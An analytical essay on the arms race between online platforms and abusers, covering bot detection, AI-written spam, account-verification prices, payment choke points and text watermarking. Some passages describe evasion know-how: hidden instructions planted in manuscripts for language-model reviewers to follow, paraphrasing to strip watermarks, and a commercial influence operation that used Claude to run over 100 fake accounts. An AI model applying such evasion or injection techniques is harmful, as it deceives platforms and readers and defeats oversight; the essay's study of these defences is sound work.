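The first wave of bots lasted until about 2011. They had few followers, little personal information and obvious signs of automation, so a program could identify them individually. The second wave had detailed profiles and no longer repeated the same message. These bots often followed one another to look popular, which made their networks easy to see. Between 2011 and 2013, Chao Yang and colleagues built a classifier that detected this second wave accurately.

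The classifier then failed on the third wave, which spread from 2016. Those bots used stolen names and photographs, had many real friends, and mixed a few malicious messages with many harmless ones. People often controlled them part of the time. Platforms removed 5% of these newer bots, compared with 60% of older ones. In an experiment, hundreds of experienced social media users recognised 91% of older bots and 24% of newer ones. The older accounts may have been online longer when the researchers checked them, which could explain part of the gap in removals.

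For a platform that judges accounts one by one, this is a large rise in the abusers' success rate. But several teams had already begun, in 2012 or 2013, to build detectors that compare accounts with one another. One detector writes each account's activity as a string of letters, one for each kind of action, and looks for long sequences that many accounts share. People rarely do the same things in the same order, so a shared sequence suggests that one operator controls the accounts. Cresci classified 236 published detectors and found that in 2018, for the first time, new detectors of groups outnumbered new detectors of individual accounts.

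The change resembles chase dynamics more than escalation on a single scale. Individual bots became more convincing, and detectors stopped relying on how convincing each account looked. Operators can fix a poor profile more easily than they can give up coordination, because making a message look popular requires many accounts to promote it. Small or loosely coordinated groups can still escape detection, but a small group can't amplify a message as much. Detecting coordination also produces false positives, since fans or activists who act together can look automated.

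Simple bots remained in use after sophisticated ones appeared. Vendors still sold fake followers, which only have to follow the buyer, and Cresci's team could detect them with 19 basic features. Abusers seem to adopt more elaborate disguises only where simple ones no longer work.

Cresci thought bots were ahead of detectors in 2020. Researchers and platforms generally began work on a new detector only after noticing a new kind of abuse, which left abusers free to operate in the meantime. The influence of bots did not seem to have decreased despite the growing number of detectors. But researchers disagreed about how much influence bots had, so the lack of an apparent decrease is weak evidence that bots were ahead.

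### Reddit's visible and hidden bots

A more recent study, *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026), covers two decades of bots on Reddit. Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to accounts they think are automated, and two public projects collect these votes. The researchers selected 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes and sorted them into 18 types by what, when and where they posted.

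The number of active bots on Reddit grew until the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022. The decline began more than a year before July 2023, when Reddit started charging for access to the interface that lets outside programs read and post. All 18 types of bot still existed in 2026, in roughly the same proportions as before. AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot, came to produce about ten times as much activity as all the other bots combined.

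These results contradict the idea that bot populations always grow, but they are weak evidence about abusers. Most of the accounts in the study were openly automated and helpful, such as bots that answered questions about anime, and covert bots often delete their accounts before they collect ten votes. Sun and colleagues warn that language models may also have made bots harder to recognise, in which case users would label fewer of them even if their number was growing. This could account for some of the later decline, but it can't easily explain why the decline began, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

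Bots have been active on Reddit without being detected. In April 2025, The Washington Post (2025) reported that the University of Zurich had confirmed that one of its research projects used chatbots in Reddit forums. The moderators of the forum involved, where people invite others to change their minds, learned of the experiment from the researchers. Abusers have no reason to disclose their bots, so nobody knows how many similar accounts remain.

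#### Name tags and proof of a human

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules for bots. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), permitted bots would carry an [App] label, Reddit would continue to remove spam accounts, and some users would have to show that they were human. CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* reports that Reddit was already removing about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, many of them before anyone could see them.

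Once permitted bots carry a label, an unlabelled account that posts automatically is suspicious whatever it posts, so Reddit doesn't have to decide whether a language model wrote a particular comment.

Huffman said Reddit would ask users to prove they were human only in "rare" cases, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. At first, users would confirm with a passkey or Face ID, Apple's face recognition, and Reddit was considering World ID, a face-scanning scheme from a company run by Sam Altman. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. This makes false positives less harmful, because a user Reddit wrongly suspects can complete a check instead of losing the account. But the check shows only that a person is present at that moment, and the same person could let a program write everything afterwards.

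In June 2026 Huffman said bots had become harder to manage as AI improved, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026), but a few weeks later Reddit reported the 20% fall in exposure to spam. Both could be true if Reddit is working harder and achieving more, which would mean that methods and perhaps spending are escalating while abusers get less of what they want. But both statements come from a company that sells advertising and licenses its users' posts to AI developers. Advertisers and developers pay for human attention and opinions, so Reddit has a strong interest in appearing to have bots under control.

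#### Spam written for chatbots

Some of the new spam on Reddit is aimed at chatbots. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing by brands that want chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them. OpenAI and Google have deals to use Reddit's content, and Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most often.

The usual measure of prevalence, the share of views that are abusive, does not capture this kind of abuse well. A comment that a dozen people read on Reddit barely changes that share, but it may reach thousands of people elsewhere if a chatbot repeats its recommendation. Search Engine Journal reports a Cornell Tech study in which a single planted comment could change what an AI recommended. In June 2026 Google began enforcing a rule against attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" in its search engine.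 The rule is hard to enforce at the source because the comment may be on a legitimate website that belongs to someone else.

Google's search engine went through a similar change. In 1999 its founders published PageRank, a method that ranks a web page partly by the links that lead to it. Spammers then began paying each other for links, according to Google's account of its work against spam. In both cases a new way of choosing what people see created a new target, so the contest widened without either side having to get better at attacking or defending the old one.

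### Google's research on AI spam networks

Like bot researchers, companies that fight AI-written spam have moved away from judging texts one at a time. According to *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written company blogs, platforms such as Google have changed their policies because word-based detectors become unreliable once someone rewords AI text. YouTube, for instance, looks at coordination between accounts, upload pace and repeated story templates.

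Google researchers Mathur, Liu and colleagues give the most detailed description of such a system in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. They explain that AI lets abusers produce endless variations of the same video, so a filter that looks for exact copies fails. The first part of their system groups channels that one person or program probably controls, using signals such as the timing of their activity. The second checks whether the videos look mass-produced, based partly on their wording and partly on how soon and how often each channel uploads. The system treats a group as malicious only when both parts flag it, to protect people who experiment with AI tools on their own.

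Mathur and colleagues also report that abusers respond by repeatedly altering their videos to stay just below the threshold for a violation, and by sending viewers to scams on other sites. Abusers in the threshold game behave this way while disguise still takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. But the paper gives no measurements of these changes over time, so it can't show whether each new disguise takes more effort or whether abusers' success rate is changing.

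The system is designed to avoid wrongful removals, so it misses a good deal of abuse. For AI-narrated stories, 95% of its automatic decisions against an item were correct, and these decisions caught 83% of the violations. For sexual content, the figures were 95% and 68%. People review the uncertain cases, so the share of violations that escapes in the end may be smaller. The researchers report that less than 1% of decisions were later overturned, but this probably understates the error rate, because some people who lose a channel never appeal.

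Google has published conflicting accounts of how the system was used. In one version of the abstract, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that a major video platform deployed it and closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. In another, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe only a test on 16,250 suspicious channels a week, with a false positive rate below 0.05%. The first version reports that the system saved about 83 hours of human review, and the second reports more than 1,100 hours a week. The full paper omits the 130,000 and 50,000 figures. Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months*.

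Even if the larger figures are correct, they count removals, not the spam channels that remained. They also imply that the average group had fewer than three channels. Small groups leave little evidence of coordination, so abusers who kept their groups small might escape more often. *The Synthetic Gap*, a second paper from Google, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, acknowledges that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps", meaning they miss some of the networks they are meant to find.

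Engineers sometimes update such a system because a new tool has come out, not because abusers have adopted countermeasures. Mathur, Liu and colleagues designed theirs so that engineers can quickly retrain a small add-on when a company releases a new video generator. So an outside observer couldn't count every update as a round in an arms race.

### What AI companies report about misuse

AI companies' reports are the best evidence of deliberate adaptation because the companies can see what abusers ask their models to do. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network that asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, or apparently deleted them by hand. Internet users had been discussing these dashes for months as a sign of AI writing. The change took almost no effort, and the scammers made it in response to what they thought readers would notice.

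An operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 prepared for suspicion in another way, by instructing its fake accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. The operation was a commercial service that sold political influence, and it used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share.

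Abusers also change tools after a company bans them. OpenAI's 2024 ban disrupted a Russian operation called Stop News, but the company found the operation active again in 2025. The operators were using ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, which they apparently generated with other companies' models. Mathur, Liu and colleagues report that abusers often choose open models, which anyone can run without supervision, or strip out the hidden data that identifies AI output. When an operation uses several companies' tools, each company sees only part of what it does.

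Most of the operations in these reports reached few people. Meta said in May 2025 that it had removed networks from Iran, China and Romania before they built up authentic audiences. Anthropic found that the influence service's accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seem to have preferred a steady presence to sudden popularity, so the absence of a viral post doesn't mean they failed. The Russian operation behind the sham research institute was an exception, since some of its false claims spread widely.

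Poor writing does not seem to have limited the others. Google reported in January 2025 that influence operators used Gemini mainly for research, translation and drafting. These uses save time, but an operation still needs an audience, and hardly anyone sees a comment from an account without followers, however fluent it is. An abuser without an audience therefore gains little by evading a text detector and does the platform little harm.

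The low reach partly reflects how these cases come to light. An operation that a company bans early will be reported as having had little reach, and one that nobody discovered won't be reported. The companies also decide which cases to publish, and they have reasons to choose those that make them look vigilant and to emphasise that their models gave abusers little help. None of the reports estimates what share of all AI-written propaganda or fraud the company detected, so they can't show whether the abusers' success rate is rising or falling.

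### A platform that lost

Digg, a site where users share links and vote on them, reopened to the public in early 2026 and closed within months. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed an "unprecedented" number of AI agents and automated accounts, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). Chowdhry reports in *Digg* that the site had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own and outside companies' tools. But the bots manipulated posts, comments and votes so quickly that users could no longer trust the rankings.

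Mezzell also acknowledged that Digg had failed to attract enough people away from established platforms, and a company in that position may prefer to emphasise the bots. The two problems probably made each other worse. On a site with few human voters, a small number of fake votes can decide what reaches the front page, but would make little difference on Reddit.

Digg's contest with abusers ended in defeat for the platform instead of escalating forever. Reddit, YouTube and Gmail can publish figures for many years because they survived. As with the newts and snakes, a history based on survivors leaves out the platforms that abusers helped to close. Attackers may win more often on small or new sites than the records of large ones suggest.

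### Evasion and side effects in peer review

An arms race should be easier to observe in scholarly publishing, because conferences announce their rules on known dates and many keep the papers and reviews. Wang and colleagues use this record to separate two possible results of a new defence, evasion and side effects. Evasion is a change someone makes in response to the defence, such as rewording AI text until it passes a detector. A side effect is a burden the defence creates even if nobody tries to evade it, such as false accusations or extra work for staff who handle appeals.

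The distinction matters for the third premise of the argument for endless escalation, that the platform must respond or lose ground. Suppose a conference adopts a detector and has to hire two people to handle complaints from wrongly accused authors. Its spending has risen, and may rise again when it buys a better detector. This looks like an arms race from the outside, even though no author has adapted.

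An audit at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, shows how easily a measurement can change without any change in behaviour. In 2026 the organisers ran a detector on 969 papers. With its default settings, the detector gave 28.2% of them the highest possible AI score. When the organisers analysed the same papers in 100-word passages, only 12.7% received a high-confidence AI label, a difference of about 150 papers.

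To detect AI-written reviews, some conferences have switched from analysing style to hiding an instruction in the manuscript that a person won't notice but a language model will follow, such as to cite a particular random reference. In tests, an average of 98.6% of AI-written reviews contained the planted citation. ICML, another machine-learning conference, used hidden markers in 2026, checked the results by hand, and penalised reviewers caught using language models after agreeing not to. Reviewers who know about the trick could remove the hidden text or reword the review. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible, but they found no study that tracked how reviewers responded to such a defence and what the conference did next.

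Evidence on whether the rules work is also thin. AI-assisted writing, as far as detectors can measure it, has grown at a similar rate in journals with and without AI policies. Authors may be ignoring the policies, or they may be complying with them, since many policies permit AI assistance if authors disclose it. The comparison also lacks the policies' adoption dates, so nobody can compare each journal before and after.

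## Cost measurements: where adaptation is expensive and where the platform has the advantage

In the predator–prey models, whether a contest settled depended partly on the penalties for attack and defence. In the threshold example, abusers gave up once disguise became too expensive. Researchers have measured some of what real abusers pay and earn.

An abuser who is after money has a reason to post only while

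(1 − d)·r > k

where d is the share of messages that the platform blocks, r is the expected return on a message that gets through, and k is the cost of each message, blocked or not. Suppose r is $0.001, as it would be if one unblocked message in 100,000 brought in $100. If each message costs $0.0005, the platform makes abuse unprofitable by blocking 50% of messages. If each costs $0.00005, the platform has to block 95%.

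The break-even success rate is k/r, so if k falls tenfold, a platform can let through only a tenth as many messages. A platform that blocked 90% would have been safe at the first price but not at the second. Cheaper writing can therefore force a platform to respond even if abusers have not adapted to its detector.

But k includes everything an abuser pays for, such as accounts, delivery and web addresses. If writing makes up $0.00045 of the original $0.0005, making the text free lowers k only to $0.00005. Any later change in the required blocking rate has to come from the other costs or from r.

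### What bulk spam cost and earned

Writing was never a large part of the cost of bulk spam, because one text can go to millions of people. In 2008, researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of its spam emails to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Storm sent almost 350 million of these emails over 26 days. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, and filters then removed an unknown share. The copied site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent.

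The purchases would have totaled $2,732, or about $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million, about ten times what the emails brought in. Because the spam continued, the researchers suspected that Storm's operators also ran the pharmacy campaign and paid for little except a few programmers. The team had seen roughly 1.5% of the botnet, which implied sales of about $3.5 million a year for the whole botnet. They warned that 28 sales were a small sample from one kind of spam. If they were right about who ran the campaign, its profit margin was thin enough that a modest rise in costs would have made it unprofitable.

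AI lowers costs much more where someone used to write each message separately. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, a collection by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, lists 50 kinds of communication that used to take effort, from product reviews to letters to politicians. In one example, a Californian cybersecurity firm cut the time it took to draft a personalised sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. At a wage of $20 an hour, the labour cost per email fell from $5 to $0.25. If a fraudulent email written with the same care earned $10 on average when it got through, a defender would have had to block 50% of such emails at the old cost to wipe out the sender's profit, and 97.5% at the new one.

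Narayanan also cites a Columbia University study which found that AI wrote 51% of spam emails by April 2025. This shows that spammers adopted AI, but not that more of their spam reached inboxes. A security company reports that people click on AI-written phishing emails more than four times as often as on human-written ones, but Narayanan notes that nobody has independently replicated its figures. If the company is right, AI raises r as well as lowering k. In the opening example, a fourfold rise in r and the tenfold fall in k would together raise the required blocking rate from 50% to 98.75%.

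### The price of a fake account

Most platforms send a code by text message to anyone who opens an account, so an abuser needs a working phone number for each account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

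The table combines those prices with the break-even formula. It assumes that r is $0.001, that the platform closes each account after 1,000 messages, and that the abuser has no other costs.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a verification | Cost per message | Share the platform must block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.00008 | 92% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.0001 | 90% |
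| United States | $0.26 | $0.00026 | 74% |
| Australia | $3.24 | $0.00324 | none |
| Japan | $4.93 | $0.00493 | none |

An account at the Australian or Japanese price costs more than its messages can earn, even if all of them get through. The speed of bans matters as much as the price. If the platform closed accounts after 100 messages instead of 1,000, a British number would cost $0.001 per message, which is the entire return per message.

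The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms block them. Physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers but require banks of phones. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another, mostly because of the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. At $0.10 per attempt, a verified account would cost about $0.48 from the first vendor and $0.11 from the second.

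Strict rules in one country protect a platform only if abusers need a phone number from that country. Facebook users can't easily tell where an account was registered, so someone can register one in Russia and use it to post about an American election. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, which reveal the country. Verifications for them cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average, compared with about $0.10 for X and Instagram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, while Facebook and Instagram prices showed no link with elections. The researchers think influence operations increased demand because they needed local numbers.

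These prices come from a few vendors' listings and reflect demand as well as the difficulty of passing a check, so a high price doesn't prove that a platform is well defended. State operations may use their own equipment and never appear in the market. Still, prices for most platforms are low. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial". At the average price for X, verifying every account in a network of 1,140 AI-run bots would cost $114.

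### Private data and checks on new accounts

A verified account may not last long, because the platform can see how its owner registered it and what else happened at the same time. For a study published in 2013, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants (roughly $0.04 each) and used them to build classifiers that recognised other accounts registered from the same template. With Twitter's help, they found that the method caught 95% of the fakes. Only about 58 in every million flags were wrong (a precision of 99.9942%), far fewer than a text detector would produce if fakes were rare.

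Twitter then suspended millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. The merchants didn't raise their prices, but a buyer now paid for ten accounts to get one that worked, so the price of a working account rose from about $0.04 to $0.42. Two weeks later, 50% of new purchases arrived suspended, and a working account cost about $0.08.

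In this measured round of adaptation, the merchants recovered much of their position within two weeks, but a working account still cost twice as much as before. The study doesn't show whether a second round would have raised the price further or whether the merchants would have adapted more cheaply once they knew what to change.

Identity checks can raise the cost of abuse more permanently, but honest users have to pass them too. Suppose a check takes one minute and a platform has 10 million honest sign-ups a year. Honest users then spend about 167,000 hours a year on checks, while an abuser who opens 10,000 accounts spends 167 hours, which costs $2,500 at $15 an hour. If the platform checks only accounts that look suspicious, as Reddit does, and 2% of honest newcomers look suspicious, honest users spend only about 3,300 hours. The abuser still spends 167 hours if all the fake accounts look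 suspicious.

The burden is more than time, because some people have no suitable document and others, such as dissidents or people asking about an illness, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers instead. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. The trade shifted to numbers from other countries, which vendors based in Russia continued to sell.

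### Payment choke points

Selling goods through spam requires a domain name, a server and a way to take payment. A team that included some of the Storm researchers bought drugs, software and imitation watches from spam-advertised sites to see which of these was hardest to replace. They found thousands of companies that could host a site. Domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk, so losing one hardly mattered.

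Banks were much scarcer. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported the team's central finding, that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis handled payments for 95% of the goods advertised in spam. A seller who lost a bank had to find another that would accept a risky business, and the team found no provider that would open an account in less than five days. When the team placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers still used the same banks. Others had switched, almost always to banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

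The team proposed that American banks that issue credit cards refuse certain payments to the banks on such a list. With a small number of test purchases, investigators could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. This would reverse the pattern in most of the contests described so far, where the attacker changes methods faster than the defender can respond.

Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The choke point also exists only where customers pay by card. A fraudster who asks for cryptocurrency, gift cards or a bank transfer avoids the card companies, and a propagandist may have nothing to sell. Even for card payments, a social media platform needs the banks' help to close the choke point.

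### Recognising known material

Once a person has judged one item abusive, a platform can block thousands of copies with little extra work. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, does this for images. It reduces each image to a short code that changes little when someone resizes the image, and compares that code with the codes of known abusive images.

Email providers apply the same principle to computers that send spam. The Storm researchers checked about 41,000 of the botnet's hijacked machines against a shared blacklist, and 81% appeared on it at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. The blacklist did not stop Storm, partly because many small mail domains seemed to use no effective filter. Storm could also replace its machines.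 The researchers estimated that its emails spreading the botnet software could infect 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day.

AI-generated variations can defeat this kind of matching, but if they all lead to the same website, phone number or cryptocurrency address, a platform can match that instead. How much a spammer spends on replacing $1 domains depends on how long each one lasts. If a platform blocks each domain after 100,000 emails, the spammer spends $10 per million emails on domains alone, more than the $8 per million that Storm's pharmacy campaign would have taken in sales.

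Abusers can hide a link's final address behind one or more redirects. About a third of the web addresses in the payment study redirected visitors at least once, often through a free hosting service or a hacked website. A platform then has to follow the link to see where it leads, and it can't block an entire hosting service without blocking that service's honest users.

### Bans by AI providers

AI companies can ban abusers before any message reaches a platform, and a ban affects every platform where the abuser posts. But an abuser can open another account or switch to another company, as the Russian operation Stop News apparently did after OpenAI banned it.

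Downloadable models weaken bans further, since there is no account to close once someone has a copy. The abuser then has to pay for computing, but short messages need very little. If running a small model costs $0.30 per million tokens (the words and parts of words that it processes), a 150-token message costs $0.000045, close to the lower price in the break-even example.

Bans are likely to matter most for abuse that requires the best models, such as a program that manages a hundred convincing personalities for months. They are likely to matter less for a parcel-delivery scam, because a weaker model can write the few plausible sentences it requires.

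### The request for money

However a scammer words the messages, they must eventually ask for money. They can postpone the request by starting with small talk and then moving the conversation to another app, where the platform can't read it. This may defeat a filter that judges single messages, but some victims will drop out at every extra step. Even in the Storm campaign, where buyers only had to follow a link and fill a shopping cart, 28 of 10,522 visits ended in an attempt to pay.

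Victims who drop out lower r. In the break-even example with messages at $0.00005, a platform has to block 95% of them to remove the sender's profit. If moving to another app loses half of the victims, r falls from $0.001 to $0.0005, and blocking 90% is enough. This disguise therefore pays only if it more than doubles the share of messages that get through.

No such limit protects a platform against someone who wants to promote an opinion. A comment praising a politician serves its purpose as soon as people read it, and honest supporters write similar comments. Fake engagement is also cheap. A 2022 study found that about €10 bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or 90,000 fake views.

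### Watermarks and signed provenance

A detector for AI text has to rely on whatever differences already exist between human and AI writing, unless the company that runs the model deliberately adds one with a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A model normally settles such choices with a random number, which a watermarking system derives from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match it.

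Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It chooses words by a kind of tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the key and the preceding words give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates with its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if the scores are equal. Because the scores change with the preceding words, in the long run the model chooses a word such as "grey" as often as it otherwise would.

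If two words are equally likely, the model draws the same word twice half the time, and the average score is then 0.5. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the higher of their scores averages 0.75. Watermarked text therefore scores 1 on 62.5% of its words, compared with 50% for any other text. The table shows how many watermarked texts a detector would catch at a false positive rate of at most 1%, if every word were a choice between two equally likely words. The last column assumes that someone has replaced a random tenth of the words. Each replacement also spoils the scores of the next four words, because those scores depend on the replaced word.

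| Length in words | Caught if unedited | Caught if one word in ten is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% |
| 200 | 89% | 40% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 83% |

The real system runs many rounds for each word, which provides more evidence, but real text also has many places where only one word fits. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Computer code and proofread human text also leave little room for a watermark.

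A watermark has a more predictable false positive rate than a detector that judges style, and the rate doesn't rise as people's writing habits change. This is because text written without the key scores 1 about half the time, whether the writer is a novelist, a student or someone using a second language.

#### What removes a watermark

Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, though light editing probably doesn't remove all of it. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved a more general limit on watermarking in 2023. They assumed that an attacker can judge whether an altered text is as good as the original and keep making small random changes that usually preserve its quality. An attacker who keeps only the acceptable changes eventually ends up with a nearly random choice among all good texts on the subject. A detector that still flagged the result would also flag many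 texts that never had a watermark.

The proof shows that no watermark can resist every attack that meets these assumptions, but such an attack may take many steps. In practice, an abuser can cheaply paraphrase the text with an unmarked model. If that model is good enough to write the message, the abuser could also use it from the start and have no watermark to remove.

Under C2PA, an open standard for signed provenance, a program attaches a note to an image or other file saying how it was made or edited, and signs the note with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can verify the signature, but forging one without the key is practically impossible, even with a better language model. Removing the note, however, takes no skill. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, file conversion and re-saving among the ways the note can be lost. Text pasted into a post has no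 file to carry a note. A missing signature is therefore suspicious only where nearly all honest material has one.

#### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary way to comply. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the published list of signatories, but the law applies to companies in the EU market whether they sign or not.

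Companies have implemented the duty differently. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region, and 19 of its models now support it. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Bonk (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, that OpenAI plans to mark text and code generated in the EU. If OpenAI doesn't extend the plan to other regions, abusers there will receive unmarked text.

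Downloadable models are the larger gap in watermarking. Whoever runs such a model controls how it chooses words and can switch off a watermark added at that stage. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code suggested that developers build the mark into the model during training. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) later urged the drafters to keep this measure. Further training may still remove a mark built into the model.

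Platforms also need access to the detectors. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code asks signatories to offer users a detection tool, normally for free, but classes watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable. Anthropic gives eligible organisations access to its text detector, and its examples include regulators, fact-checkers and researchers but not social media platforms. On 2 December, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quoted Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark while at OpenAI, as "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. However, restricting access makes evasion harder.

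Many posts are too short to watermark without lowering the quality of the text. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that watermarking lowers quality only in texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most scam messages and comments are shorter than that.

A detected watermark shows only that a model was probably involved, not that the post is abusive. An honest post that Claude translated will carry one too, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

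### Cheap text, repeated attempts and honest users

Cheap text lets abusers impose costs much larger than their own. At $0.00005 each, 10,000 messages cost an abuser $0.50. If the platform paid a person $0.25 to review each one, it would spend $2,500. It can reduce this cost by judging accounts instead of messages. If the messages came from 100 accounts and reviewing an account cost $1, the platform would spend $100. The abuser would also have to buy those accounts, for about $10 at the average price on X.

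Abusers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This is a great advantage when attempts are free, but a much smaller one when each failure leads to a ban. If every failure loses a $0.10 account, a success costs about $100 on average. Failures also give the platform examples to learn from.

Honest users bear part of the burden of defense. Suppose messages become ten times cheaper again, so the platform has to block 99.5% of abuse instead of 95%. It might do this by making its filter stricter, which could raise the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The filter would then block 10,000 out of a million legitimate posts instead of 1,000.

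The best evidence in Narayanan's collection of what happens when writing takes less effort comes from hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye studied 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. A letter tailored to the job used to show that the applicant was interested enough to spend time on it. Once AI could write the letters, applicants who used it received 51% more callbacks. But the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, because employers could no longer learn much about an applicant from a tailored letter. The economist Judd Kessler describes such letters as having become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

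Employers on the site responded by giving more weight to applicants' previous work, which a language model can't produce in 45 seconds. They did not try to detect AI. A platform does something similar when it trusts an account because of its age and history. In both cases, honest newcomers are the most likely to lose out, because they have no record to show.
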